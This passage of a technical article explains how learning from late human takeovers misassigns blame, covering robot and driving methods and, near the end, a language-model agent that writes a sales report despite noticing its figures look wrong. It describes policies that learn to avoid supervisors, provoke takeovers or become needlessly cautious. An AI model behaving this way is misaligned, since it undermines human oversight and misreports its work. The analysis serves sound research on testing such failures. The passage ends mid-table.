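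Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced HIL-SERL in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. It gives a reward only when an image classifier classifies the task as complete. The program keeps one store of demonstrations and another of experience from training, and draws half of each training batch from each. Human corrections go into both stores, while the robot's own actions go only into the second. Corrections therefore have more weight in training, but the program doesn't mark the actions before them as suspect.

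Luo and colleagues warn operators against repeatedly making long interventions that end in success, because these cause the value function to overestimate returns, especially early in training. They recommend making specific corrections and then letting the robot continue on its own. With this approach, HIL-SERL reached a 100% success rate on every task they tested, in most cases after one to two and a half hours of training. Evidently, some misassigned credit does not have to prevent a policy from learning. Operators stepped in less as the policies improved, so later episodes increasingly showed what the robot could do alone.

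Amin and colleagues, at the company Physical Intelligence, label actions differently in their method, RECAP. Its value function V predicts the number of steps left until success, as a negative number, and gives failed episodes a very low value. The program scores each of the robot's own actions by its *advantage*, here

V(s_{t+50}) − V(s_t) − 50,

which is 0 if 50 steps bring the robot exactly 50 steps closer to success. Actions above a threshold get the label "positive" and the rest "negative". The threshold usually makes about 40% of the robot's actions positive. The policy trains on all of them with the label as an extra input, and receives "positive" as its input when it is deployed.

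Amin and colleagues treat human corrections as positive, whatever their advantage. They call this reasonable if experts always provide good corrections, but Teegavarapu and colleagues' findings conflict with that assumption. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) applies the same rule to humanoid robots in shops.

RECAP treats the actions before a takeover like any others, and it could not identify the mistake from the rescued drive alone. The number of steps left falls by exactly 50 over any 50 steps of the recording, so a value function that fitted this drive perfectly would give every action an advantage of 0. RECAP can blame the wrong turn only by using other episodes, in which cars pointing off course took longer or failed more often than cars pointing straight. Such comparisons are possible when many episodes run without help, and each round of RECAP for box assembly included 600 episodes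 without takeovers and 360 with them.

RECAP computes each action's advantage over the next 50 actions, which its robots take in one second. An action taken half a second before a takeover therefore gets credit for half a second of human repair. A mistake made 2.2 seconds before the takeover gets none, because its one-second window ends before the human steps in.

### Labelling only what follows the last handback

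The method in *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs*, called HABC, restricts the outcome label to steps for which the current policy was responsible. (VLAs are large robot models that turn camera images and a written instruction into actions.) If nobody took over, every step gets the label. Otherwise, only the policy's actions after the last *handback*, when the human returns control, get it. For the rescued drive, this means:

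| Steps | Outcome label | Other use in training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 61 (policy) | None | None for the policy |
| 62 to 80 (human) | None | Actions to imitate and examples of progress |
| 81 to 150 (policy) | Success | Actions to imitate and examples of progress |

The rule doesn't depend on the takeover delay, so the wrong turn gets no credit whether the supervisor reacts after 5 steps or 50. But the program needs an exact record of who was in control at each step. *Physical AI* recommends logging the autonomous, human and resumed segments separately, with both the proposed and the executed actions. It counts an episode as assisted even if the policy completed the final part.

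HABC trains two estimates. One is the probability p that the policy will succeed from a given state, which it learns from the steps with an outcome label. The other is the number of steps left until success, which it learns from successful segments, including the human's. The policy then learns by imitation, and each of its own successful steps has the weight

g = 1 + tanh[(1 − p) · A_v + p · A_e].

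A_v is the change in the log odds of success during the step. A_e is 0 if the step brings success one step closer and −1 if it makes no progress. The weight depends mainly on the chance of success when success is unlikely, and on speed when it is likely. If the chance of success p is 0.9 and the odds don't change, a step with normal progress has a weight of 1 and one with no progress has a weight of 0.28. The policy's actions in failed segments have a weight of 0. Demonstrations and human corrections start with a weight of 1.

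The researchers tested HABC on a two-armed robot that had to put a marker in a soft pouch and zip it up, open a paper bag and put a bottle in it, or pack three items into a drawstring bag. Each result comes from 50 trials:

| Task | Demonstrations only | HABC, first phase | HABC, best later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pencil pouch | 36% | 60% | 92% |
| Paper bag | 44% | 78% | 88% |
| Snack bag | 12% | 22% | 38% |

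The middle column is the fairer comparison because the competing methods had the same amount of additional training. The results in the last column came after further rounds of data collection and a change that applied the weights to human corrections too. They are also from the best version the researchers observed, which tends to overstate a method's performance.

None of the comparisons isolates the effect of the labelling rule. A version of HABC without the speed estimate did better on all three tasks than a baseline that ignored the boundaries between human and policy, but the baseline also used a different value function and discarded actions below a threshold instead of weighting them. Adding the speed estimate shortened successful attempts by 55, 162 and 32 frames, but that comparison doesn't test the rule. Training HABC again with an outcome label on every step would test it.

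The handback part of the rule may have mattered little in these experiments. The operators helped in about half of the failing attempts and then completed the task themselves. Those episodes have no later policy segment to label, so the rule leaves the policy's part without an outcome.

### Correcting inflated values

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, keep the success reward but try to remove the part credited to the mistake. Their method, PACT, builds on HIL-SERL and first trains a progress model on 20 successful demonstrations, assuming that progress rises evenly from 0 to 1. In a rescued episode, PACT looks back from the takeover for the nearest point at which predicted progress fell by more than 0.045 within four steps. The suspect segment runs from that point until progress starts to rise steadily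 again, or until the takeover.

The program then compares two values at the moment of the takeover, one for the action the policy would have taken and one for the human's. If the policy's action has the higher value, the value function must be wrong, on the assumption that the human's action was better. The program uses the difference D to lower the target of every backup in the segment:

r + γ · Q(next state) − D · e^{−3(t_r − t)/(t_r − t_a)},

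where t_a and t_r are the first and last steps of the segment. Suppose the segment covers steps 40 to 61 of the rescued drive and D is 0.05. The target for step 61 falls by 0.05, but the target for the wrong turn falls by only 0.0025. As in *Res-HIL*, the correction is deliberately weaker for early actions, but with a late takeover the early action is the one at fault.

Backups partly make up for this by carrying the later reductions back to step 40. With PACT's discount of 0.98, and if D stayed at 0.05, they would lower the value of the wrong turn by about 0.26 in total. But D drops to zero once the value function ranks the human's action above the policy's, even if the success reward is still inflating the value of the wrong turn.

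The progress model might also miss the drift, because a car that is slowly leaving its lane is still getting closer to its destination. The model seems better suited to robot arms, where the segments it flagged pointed an average of 64 to 83 degrees away from the nearest demonstration, compared with 39 to 55 degrees for other segments. It therefore finds poor movement, though not necessarily the first faulty action.

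On five real-robot tasks, PACT had an average success rate of 82.5%, compared with 58.0% for HIL-SERL. The largest gain was on an assembly task, from 10% to 62.5%. Unlike the HABC experiments, these include a test of the credit correction on its own. After 30 minutes of training on a block-insertion task, PACT succeeded in 90% of trials with the correction and 60% without it. Keeping the correction but removing the loss that pulls the policy towards the human's action gave 80%. This is good evidence that the correction helps, although it covers only one task.

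Liu and colleagues also compared the learned values with the discounted reward that followed. In the suspect segments, HIL-SERL's values were on average 0.02 to 0.11 above that reward, and PACT's were 0.04 to 0.15 below it. But the reward includes the benefit of the human's rescue, so it overstates the value of the robot's mistakes. PACT's lower values could be more accurate, or they could be an overcorrection.

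A reward for the corrections themselves can spread to earlier steps in the same way. In Q-OIL, Teegavarapu and colleagues add a bonus to every step the human controls, to encourage the policy to explore similar actions. Ordinary backups would carry this bonus from step 62 back to the drift and the wrong turn. To prevent this, they train two value functions, one of which never receives a bonus. The other, which guides the policy, includes the bonus for the current step but takes the value of the next state from the first. In simulation, success stayed stable when they increased the bonus fiftyfold, whereas with a single value function it declined as the bonus grew. The reward for completing the task can still reach the mistake, because the separation blocks only the bonus.

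### The price of withholding the label

HABC's rule gives the wrong turn neither credit nor blame, because that mistake falls in the part of the recording that has no outcome label. The program therefore needs another source of information about it.

Withholding labels can also bias the estimated chance of success. Suppose a policy would succeed in 36 of 100 attempts without help, as the pencil-pouch policy did at first, and that every attempt with a takeover ends in success. The table shows the success rate a program would estimate for the start of the task:

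| Label for the policy's actions before a takeover | Takeovers in half of the failing attempts | Takeovers in half of all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 68% | 68% |
| None | 53% | 36% |
| Failure | 36% | 18% |

The middle column resembles the HABC experiments. Withholding the label reduces the error from 32 percentage points to 17, but the estimate is still too high because the unlabelled attempts would all have failed. Labelling them as failures gives the correct estimate. In the last column, supervisors take over regardless of how the attempt is going, so withholding the label gives the correct estimate and labelling the attempts as failures makes it much too low. Real supervisors probably fall between these two cases, since they sometimes take over when the agent has made no mistake.

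In the HABC experiments, half of the failing attempts ran to the end without human help. A mistake made in a rescued episode could still be blamed if it also occurred in one of those attempts, where it would get a failure label. In one rescued episode, the estimated chance of success fell sharply when the robot missed a grasp, then rose again while the human was helping. The estimate can therefore locate a mistake that has no label of its own, although HABC does not train the policy against such actions. The experimental setup would also not carry over to a real car, because nobody could let half of its failures run to the end.

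*ROVE* instead treats a takeover as a failure of the policy. Each ordinary step carries a penalty of 1, and a rescued episode carries a penalty of 500, the same as an outright failure. The penalty comes a little after the takeover because people who control a humanoid robot with their own bodies often fumble at first, and the program should not learn to value the fumbling. There is no discount, so the whole penalty can reach the original mistake. It can also reach the good actions before the mistake, and only comparisons with other episodes can show that those actions were not to blame.

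In a whiteboard-erasing task, moving the penalty to the start of the takeover lowered success from 65% to 50%, with other settings equal. Each version had 20 trials, so the difference is three trials, which is weak evidence about exactly when to apply the penalty.

*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assigns blame more narrowly, by ranking up to ten of the robot's actions before each takeover below a reference action learned from successful human control. At ten actions a second, the ranking covers at most one second and would miss the drifting car's wrong turn. The operator can also mark a state as unrecoverable, which directly gives it a low value.

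How large a penalty should be depends partly on whether the rescuer will still be there after training. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) trained simulated walking robots with an automatic controller that took over whenever a robot left a safe region. The reward-based update credits the policy's actions with everything that followed, including what the controller achieved. It leaves out the controller's actions, but the policy separately learns to imitate them when a recovery succeeds. The researchers prove that the reward-based update is correct, on average, for the policy and the controller as a team, and they assume that the controller stays on after training.

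For such a team, a mistake that the controller always repairs may do very little harm. If the drifting car will eventually drive without a supervisor, the same mistake would put it off the road, so a penalty as large as the one for failure is appropriate when the takeover was needed. If a supervisor will stay, the penalty can be smaller but should still account for the person's time and the chance that the next takeover comes too late.

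## How misplaced blame changes behaviour, and how to test for it

Nobody can tell by inspecting a trained network which of the drifting car's 22 steps got the blame, so an engineer has to infer it from how the new policy drives. Misplaced blame can produce a policy that keeps making the mistake but recovers from it, one that avoids the places where takeovers happen, one that is too cautious everywhere, or one that provokes takeovers. The first three can all make takeovers rarer, so a falling takeover rate doesn't rule them out.

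### Learning the rescue but not the prevention

A policy may be good at steering back from the edge of the lane and still turn wrongly at step 40, either because nobody demonstrated the right action at that step or because a later step was blamed for the error.

A sign of misplaced blame is that takeovers become rarer while the original error stays just as common. Suppose 100 drives contain ten wrong turns, each followed by a takeover. If the new policy recovers from nine of them by itself, takeovers fall by 90%, but the car still makes ten wrong turns. The policy also needs room to recover. In a lane half a metre narrower, the car would have 50 centimetres to spare on each side and would cross the line at about step 55, just as a correction learned for that step began.

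Zhu and colleagues point out that the supervisor then has to keep intervening until some takeovers come early enough to show how to avoid the error. One remedy is to supply that information sooner, with a demonstration that starts before the mistake or a preview that prompts earlier takeovers. Another is to add a small penalty for leaving the middle of the lane.

### Shunning the place where takeovers happen

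If a policy can avoid the states that lead up to a takeover, it never has to learn which action was wrong. For example, a delivery robot that humans mostly take over at one crossing might learn to stay on its own side of the street.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* shows this with Lunar Lander, a standard test in which a simulated craft fires its engines to land on a pad. A programmed supervisor stopped the craft whenever it was near the ground and descending too fast. When trained with RLIF, which penalises the step just before a takeover, the craft learned to keep away from the ground, so it avoided being stopped but did not land. Its behaviour also varied considerably between training runs, even with the same supervisor.

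The craft did exactly what the penalty asked for. Let φ(s, a) be the probability that the supervisor steps in when the agent takes action a in state s, and let d(s, a) be the share of its time that a policy spends on that pair, with later steps discounted. The policy's takeover rate is then

Σ d(s, a) · φ(s, a).

A craft that lands gently and a craft that hovers both score 0, as does any mixture of the two. In the paper's geometry, the possible values of d form a many-sided solid, and the policies with the fewest takeovers make up one of its faces. That face is a single point if the supervisor objects to every action except the ideal one, so avoiding takeovers is then enough to learn the task. If the supervisor objects to only one action in one state, the face is huge and most of the policies on it may be useless.

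The paper calls a supervisor *informative* if all the policies on this face do about equally well at the real task. It also proves that whenever the face contains at least two different patterns of behaviour, any rule that picks one of them will pick a worse one for some task. The goal therefore has to come from somewhere other than the takeovers.

RLIF chooses with a bonus for varied actions, which says nothing about landing. The paper's own method, RIFT (Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning), starts from a *prior policy*, usually one cloned from demonstrations, and stays close to it. At each step the new policy π receives

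−φ(s, a) − ω · D(π, π₀),

where D measures how far its choice of actions differs from that of the prior policy π₀, and ω sets how much this matters. With the settings for Lunar Lander, the second term amounts to about 0.2 times the squared distance between the new action and the old one, on a scale where each engine control runs from −1 to 1. Moving one control by 0.5 costs 0.05 per step, so 20 such steps cost as much as one takeover, ignoring the discount. The policy can afford a brief change that prevents a stop, but hovering for hundreds of steps when the prior policy would have descended is expensive.

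RIFT learned to land under the same supervisor. When the researchers made the supervisor so strict that it would have stopped even their expert, RIFT approached the pad more slowly than the expert did. If its first attempt failed, it sometimes circled back to try again.

RIFT did less well when the supervisor checked only the craft's horizontal movement. Some of its policies then crashed into the ground, which this supervisor did nothing to prevent. RIFT also needs a prior policy that contains knowledge about the task. When the researchers trained a prior policy only to avoid takeovers, it succeeded nearly half the time, and RIFT hardly changed that rate.

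To correct a robot that avoids a crossing, designers can reward it for finishing the journey or give it a prior policy that already crosses the road. Increasing the takeover penalty alone would make the avoidance worse.

### How delay affected RLIF and RIFT

The lander avoided the ground even though its supervisor reacted at once. A separate experiment in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* added delay. A programmed supervisor compared each action with that of an expert policy and, if the action was too much worse, stopped the craft a fixed number of steps later. No people took part. The paper does not name the task beside these results, but the default settings and the scores without delay point to Lunar Lander. The table gives the success rate without a supervisor, with 95% confidence intervals:

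| Delay in steps | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 ± 0.16 | 0.99 ± 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.46 ± 0.21 | 0.99 ± 0.00 |
| 8 | 0.27 ± 0.25 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| 12 | 0.44 ± 0.19 | 0.99 ± 0.01 |
| 16 | 0.39 ± 0.20 | 0.99 ± 0.00 |
| 20 | 0.35 ± 0.27 | 0.99 ± 0.00 |
| 32 | 0.01 ± 0.02 | 0.99 ± 0.00 |
| 64 | 0.02 ± 0.03 | 0.99 ± 0.01 |

RLIF's results at delays of 4 to 20 steps are too noisy to rank, and the dip at 8 steps is probably chance, but the collapse at 32 steps is clear. Lunar Lander normally simulates 50 steps a second, so 32 steps last 0.64 seconds. The drifting car makes ten decisions a second, so its 22-step delay lasts 2.2 seconds, and the 20-step Lunar Lander result is a poor guide to how the car would perform.

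The discount is unlikely to explain the collapse, since at 0.99 per step, 72% of a penalty would remain after 32 steps. More likely, the craft's state doesn't show that a stop is coming. Whether the supervisor stops the craft at step 100 depends on what it did at step 68, and by step 100 it may be flying well. The learner therefore receives penalties during ordinary flying that seem random given the craft's current state.

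The way the experiment handled short flights may have added to this. If a flight ended before the delayed stop was due, the experiment applied the stop at the last step. A craft that made an error and then landed safely could therefore be penalised for touching down, and longer delays would make this more common.

RIFT's steady score of 0.99 is good evidence that a prior policy protects against late takeovers, but much weaker evidence that blame was assigned to the right actions. A policy can also score well by staying close to a prior policy that was already good, and the delay results don't include the prior policy's own score. Finding out how much RIFT learned from the late takeovers would require comparing its score with the prior policy's.

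The drifting car is a harder case because its prior policy makes the wrong turn, so RIFT would pull the new policy weakly towards that mistake. If the full steering range of 30 degrees each way corresponds to −1 to 1, RIFT's penalty for replacing 5 degrees right with straight ahead is 0.2 × (5/30)², or about 0.006. A takeover penalty carried back from step 62 is 0.81 at step 40, so RIFT could easily unlearn the turn if the takeover penalty reached it.

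### Treating a stop as the end of the episode

When a supervisor stops an agent, the recording usually ends there. If the program treats the stop as a *termination*, meaning the task is over and no further reward or penalty can follow, the target for the last action is just its reward r. If it treats the stop as a *truncation*, meaning the recording was cut short before the task was over, the target is r + γ · V(s′), where V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state.

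The choice matters even if the program gives no penalty for takeovers. In the following example r is 0 and the discount is 0.99:

| Value still to come after the stop | Target with termination | Target with truncation | What termination teaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (a likely reward for finishing) | 0 | 0.59 | Avoid being stopped |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| −39.5 (a cost of 1 for each of 50 more steps) | 0 | −39.1 | Get stopped as soon as possible |

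In the first row, the agent loses all the reward it could still have earned when it is stopped. This loss propagates back through the value function like a takeover penalty, and when the stop is late, it likewise starts from the wrong step. In the last row, a penalty meant to make the agent work quickly makes every stop beneficial to the agent, because stopping ends the penalty.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* tested termination on Lunar Lander with the takeover penalty set to zero. Without a penalty, the new policy should have stayed close to the prior policy, but it learned to avoid stops and its success rate collapsed. RIFT uses truncation for this reason, and also because the paper's proofs assume that a stop doesn't change how the world works, whereas termination in effect adds a state the agent can't leave.

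Termination can also be a deliberate choice. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) describes a system in which a backup policy takes over whenever the agent proposes an action less safe than the one the backup would take. For the agent, each takeover leads to a final state with a reward of −1. This makes sense if takeovers should never happen and if they respond immediately to the proposed action. Neither condition holds very well when a human takes over 22 steps late.

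Truncation also has a weakness, because the program has to estimate V(s′) in a state from which it may have no data. If the supervisor switches the car off at step 62, the value of that state is a guess. If the supervisor drives on, the recording continues but then shows what the human achieved. In any case, a log should distinguish between a finished task, a crash and a stop by the supervisor, because only the first two are real endings.

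### Excessive caution

An overcautious policy has learned to treat ordinary actions as dangerous, usually because harmless actions before each takeover fell within a long blame window or received a strong penalty. A car running this policy brakes for no reason, waits too long at junctions or doesn't set off at all.

Late takeovers make misplaced blame worse if the agent was already correcting itself when the human stepped in. Li and colleagues suspected this had happened in the HACO experiments, where a constant takeover penalty taught their car to stay at its starting point.

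Caution and avoidance both reduce takeovers, but an engineer can tell them apart by comparing how the car drives on different roads. A cautious car drives slowly even where nobody has ever taken over, while a car that avoids one crossing drives normally everywhere else.

Counting how often an action precedes a takeover makes the problem worse, because common actions are in the window more often. Suppose a car approaches a crossing 800 times, and the supervisor takes over 100 times:

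| Approach | Number of approaches | Followed by a takeover | Takeover rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 600 | 60 | 10% |
| Fast | 200 | 40 | 20% |

A program that counts marked actions assigns more blame to slow approaches than to fast ones, 60 to 40. Comparing rates at the same crossing correctly shows that fast approaches are twice as risky. Those rates can't be calculated without the uneventful drives, so part of the remedy is to keep them. The other part is to discard doubtful actions instead of penalising them.

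### Provoking takeovers

If a takeover brings reward, the agent becomes more likely to repeat the actions that cause it. Peng and colleagues found this in a pilot experiment before they developed Proxy Value Propagation. They gave the agent a reward of 1 for every step under human control. It learned to misbehave constantly because that made the human take over, and it learned nothing useful however much the human helped.

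This is almost certainly because the human's driving earns a discounted total of 39.5 over a 50-step takeover, while driving well without help earns 0. A reward of −1 for the agent's rejected proposals couldn't offset this, because ordinary backups can't use those proposals.

An agent can learn to force takeovers even without an explicit reward for human control. HACO without its takeover cost had no such reward, but its value function described how well the human and the agent drove together. Li and colleagues explain that an agent can exploit this by driving off the road whenever it is near the edge, which forces the human to step in, but this policy fails as soon as the agent has to drive alone.

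Teegavarapu and colleagues showed how such a reward spreads in a 20-by-20 grid, where an agent had to reach a goal with help from an imperfect expert. With a single value function, the bonus for the expert's steps spread backwards until every square the agent had visited looked valuable, and the agent got stuck. When they kept the bonus out of the backups, the values rose steadily towards the goal and the agent reached it.

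During training, the sign of this problem is a takeover rate that stays high or rises while the policy is supposedly improving. The trend is more informative than the level, because a weak policy also needs many takeovers at first. The remedy is to prevent any reward from the human's steps from reaching the actions before them, and to add a penalty when a takeover starts.

### Separating delay from an uninformative supervisor

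A policy that avoids the task may have learned from takeovers that came too late or contained too little information. The two causes need different remedies. Correcting the timing would not have helped the lander that stayed off the ground, because its supervisor was never late.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* varied the two separately. In experiments without delay, the supervisor stopped the craft when the expected future reward of its action fell short of the expert's by more than a threshold of 1, 3 or 5 points. RLIF did well with strict supervisors and worse with lenient ones, whereas RIFT improved on its prior policy at all three thresholds.

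The researchers also made the supervisor unreliable:

| Supervisor's errors | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Stops 80% of good flights needlessly | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| Stops 99% of good flights needlessly | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Misses 80% of the steps that call for a stop | 0.31 | 0.99 |
| Misses 99% of the steps that call for a stop | 0.20 | 0.95 |

RLIF's figures have margins of roughly 0.15 to 0.25, so only its lowest scores clearly differ from the first row. Missed stops harmed RIFT's performance less than needless ones did. A missed stop only weakens the average penalty, but a needless stop also cuts off the rest of the flight, so the learner gets no data on how it would have ended.

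Missed stops and delay overlap in practice, because a supervisor who only glances at the screen now and then will miss some stops and make others late. If a fault persists and the supervisor misses 90% of the steps that call for a stop, they stop the agent on average at the tenth such step.

With a simulator, an engineer can train the same method under four supervisors: strict and prompt, strict and late, lenient and prompt, and lenient and late. If the method succeeds with the strict, prompt supervisor but fails with the strict, late one, the delay is causing the failure. If it fails with the lenient, prompt one, the takeovers don't provide enough information about the task, and the engineer should add a reward or a prior policy. A method can fail for both reasons at once.

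With recordings of real people, the engineer can't make the supervisor react sooner. But if some of the mistakes are known, the engineer can move each takeover mark back to the true mistake and retrain the policy. If the policy then stops avoiding the task, the delay was causing the avoidance. If it still parks at the kerb with every mark in the right place, better timing won't help.

### Planting errors and sweeping the delay

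An engineer who plants errors to measure a supervisor's reaction time can use the same recordings to test whether a learner blames the right step. In each of, say, 200 simulated drives, a program inserts a wrong turn at a random step and hides its position from the learner. After training, the engineer ranks the steps before each takeover by how much blame they received. For a value function, a step's blame is the gap in value between the action taken and the best alternative in the same state.

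One possible score is how often the planted error is among the three most blamed steps. With 62 steps, random guessing would succeed about 5% of the time. A fairer baseline is a learner that uses only the supervisor's usual delay and always picks the three most likely steps. Under the illustrative curve with a mean of 2 seconds, it would succeed about 13% of the time. A method would have to clearly beat 13% to show that it has learned anything from the actions themselves.

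The program should also plant harmless oddities, such as an equally sharp turn where the road is wide. A learner that blames whatever looks unusual would pass the first test, but it would blame these oddities too.

The next step is to test how much delay the method can tolerate. The engineer starts with an artificial supervisor that takes over promptly, delays its takeovers by 0, 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps, and trains a new policy at each setting. The settings should have the same number of takeovers and a similar amount of human driving, or the comparison will confuse the effect of delay with the effect of the amount of data. Each setting needs several training runs because single runs can be misleading, as RLIF's margins of around 0.2 show. Repeating the sweep with delays drawn at random from a realistic distribution would also be useful, because a learner might handle a constant delay but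 fail when the delay varies.

Teegavarapu and colleagues compared learning methods under three artificial supervisors and found that the ranking depended on the supervisor. HIL-SERL improved when takeovers came at random. When takeovers followed poor actions, it did worse but HG-DAgger benefited. Only the supervisor that responded to stalled progress produced the same ranking as people did.

The quality of the corrections also matters. HG-DAgger was competitive when the corrections were flawless. To simulate real people, Teegavarapu and colleagues had their artificial supervisor steer with a half-trained policy that succeeded only 50 to 70% of the time. An engineer who tests with a perfect expert will probably overrate methods that copy the human.

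### Restarting the drifting car

Planted errors show how a method performs on average. To check a particular recording, the engineer can restart the simulator from saved states and see which action changed the outcome. Each restart forces one first action, then lets the old policy drive for ten seconds with no supervisor. Small random changes in wind and steering make the outcomes vary. With 100 restarts per row, the results for the drifting car might look like this:

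| Restart at | First action | Drives that leave the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Step 40 | 5° right, as recorded | 88 of 100 |
| Step 40 | Straight | 4 of 100 |
| Step 41 | Straight, as recorded | 89 of 100 |
| Step 41 | 5° left | 5 of 100 |
| Step 50 | Straight, as recorded | 90 of 100 |
| Step 50 | Firmly left | 6 of 100 |
| Step 61 | Straight, as recorded | 100 of 100 |
| Step 61 | Firmly left | 98 of 100 |

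In an invented example, replacing the recorded action at step 40 lowers the failure rate by 84 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 7 points. Replacing the action at step 61 makes almost no difference, so a learner that assigns most of the blame to step 61 is wrong.

Step 50 shows the same 84-point difference as step 40, because a firm correction would have saved the drive there too. To tell the two steps apart, the engineer also needs to know how much danger the car was in before each action. Suppose that when the policy chooses its own action at step 40, the car leaves the lane in 6 of 100 restarts. The recorded turn created the danger by raising that risk to 88%. By step 50 the risk was already about 90%, and holding the wheel straight left it there instead of reducing it.

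This comparison works because the policy only occasionally makes the wrong turn. If it made that turn every time it reached that stretch of road, restarts from steps 30, 40 and 41 would all fail at about the same rate, with no jump in risk to reveal the mistake. Forcing the car to go straight at step 40 would still reveal it.

The restarts also give an estimate of how far apart the learned values should be. The takeover penalty is worth 0.81 at step 40, and turning raises the failure rate by 84 percentage points, so the value of going straight should exceed the value of turning by about 0.81 × 0.84, or 0.68. This assumes that each failure would lead to a takeover about as late as the recorded one, and that the value function describes the old policy.

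After training, the engineer restarts the new policy from points before and after the mistake. Restarts from step 30 test whether it avoids the wrong turn, while restarts from step 41, when the car is already pointing off course, test whether it can recover. Suppose the old policy turned wrongly in 20 of 200 restarts from step 30 and the new one in 19 of 200, while failures from step 41 fell from 89 in 100 to 8 in 100. The new policy has learned to recover from the mistake, but there is no sign that it has learned to avoid it.

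Detecting a change in rare mistakes takes many more trials than this. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in wrong turns from 10% to 5%, the engineer needs about 430 restarts of each policy. The rescue test needs far fewer, since almost every drive from step 41 used to fail.

A restart is accurate only if the simulator saves and restores the speed and direction of every vehicle, any commands still in progress and any memory the policy carries over from earlier steps. With a robot arm, people can put the objects back roughly where they were. For a real car, the engineer has to rebuild the scene in a simulator and, before using it, check that the recorded actions reproduce the recorded drift.

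### Measuring success without the supervisor

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* reports two measures for each policy: how often it completes the task with no supervisor present, and how often the supervisor steps in when there is one. The lander that avoided the ground would have looked excellent on the second measure alone. For the car, an engineer could add average speed and the share of drives that stray far from the middle of the lane. Invented results for five policies show how the measures work together:

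| Policy | Supervised drives with a takeover | Unsupervised drives that reach the destination in time | Average speed | Unsupervised drives more than 50 cm off centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 70% | 10 m/s | 32% |
| Learned only the rescue | 5% | 94% | 10 m/s | 31% |
| Avoids the difficult crossing | 2% | 40% | 10 m/s | 3% |
| Too cautious | 3% | 55% | 4 m/s | 2% |
| Provokes takeovers | 90% | 5% | 10 m/s | 92% |

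The policy that learned only the rescue passes both of the paper's measures and can be identified only from the last column. Success should also require reaching a fixed destination within a time limit, or the car that avoids the crossing could count as successful by taking a long detour.

Engineers can't remove the supervisor to test a car on a public road. Instead, they can count a drive as successful only if the car reaches its destination without a takeover, which is the closest substitute. This underrates the policy when supervisors step in needlessly, so engineers should replay each takeover in a simulator to check whether the car would have recovered.

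## Finding the faulty step when a user stops a software agent late

Language-model agents do office and programming work by calling tools. The agent reads a file, runs a program or sends an email, then uses the result to choose its next call. One call can take a second and the next ten minutes, so it makes more sense to measure the takeover delay in steps than in seconds. A user may notice an error only after the agent has taken many more steps that build on it.

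Suppose a manager asks an agent to add up September's sales by region, in euros, and email a report to the regional offices:

| Step | Agent's action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the tables in the company's database | It finds the orders table |
| 2 | Opens the table's description | One line of a long page states that amounts are in cents |
| 3 | Writes a program that loads the amounts as euros | There is no error message. To save space, the software then deletes the long page from the agent's history |
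| 4 to 8 | Removes duplicates, subtracts refunds, picks out September, adds up each region and draws a chart | Every figure is a hundred times too high |
| 9 | Compares the figures with August's report | The average order is 4,800 euros, against 48 in August |
| 10 | Writes the report anyway | The report is ready to send |
| 11 | None | The manager opens the report and stops the agent |
| 12 | Divides the amounts by 100 and reruns everything, after the manager points out the size of the totals | The average order is 48 euros |

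The agent makes the wrong assumption at step 3, eight steps before the user stops it. A fixed window of the last five actions would cover steps 6 to 10 and miss the assumption.

### When people stop software agents

Data on real users show how often people step in, but not how many steps after the mistake they do so. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which run at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Coding agents can run much longer. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) counted 761 million model calls in 13 million GitHub Copilot sessions from June 2026, or about 59 per session, with nearly one tool call per model call.

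Users mostly object once the agent has finished. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions for *SWE-chat* from programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, interrupted it in 4.5% of turns, where a turn is everything the agent does in response to one message. They objected after 45.7% of turns, when the agent had already carried out every step.

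Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users interrupt the agent in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users also more often let the agent act without approving each step first, so they may be interrupting it instead of checking its steps in advance. The figures don't measure whether experienced users also wait longer before stepping in, as experienced operators did in the tunnel-robot study.

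Users often interrupt an agent for reasons other than a mistake. Anthropic had a language model sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users already had enough help (7%), wanted to do the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%). *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) describes people who took over to get past a captcha or to prevent the agent from making a mistake.

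Even a justified complaint may not identify the faulty step. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 sessions and extracted 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to what an agent had done. They analysed each session as a whole, because an objection in turn 8 might make sense only in light of an instruction in turn 3. The language model that sorted the episodes could not determine the cause from the log in 27% of all episodes and in about half of the episodes involving faulty code.

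The lack of a complaint from the user is weak evidence that the agent has made no mistakes. In an experiment cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 36 people oversaw a coding agent and felt confident while missing defects that produced no visible error.

### New errors, missed corrections and inherited consequences

*Of Errors and Echoes* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents ECHO, a training method that separates the action that caused a problem from the actions that merely passed it on. An action is a *new error* if information the agent could see at the time should have prevented it. It is a *missed correction* if an error already exists and the agent can see the evidence and has a permitted way to respond, but continues anyway. It is an *inherited consequence* if it builds on an earlier error that the agent cannot yet see. A fourth label, *successful correction*, requires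 a result confirming the repair.

For the sales report, the labels and the resulting changes to the training signal would be:

| Step | Label | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | New error | −0.21 |
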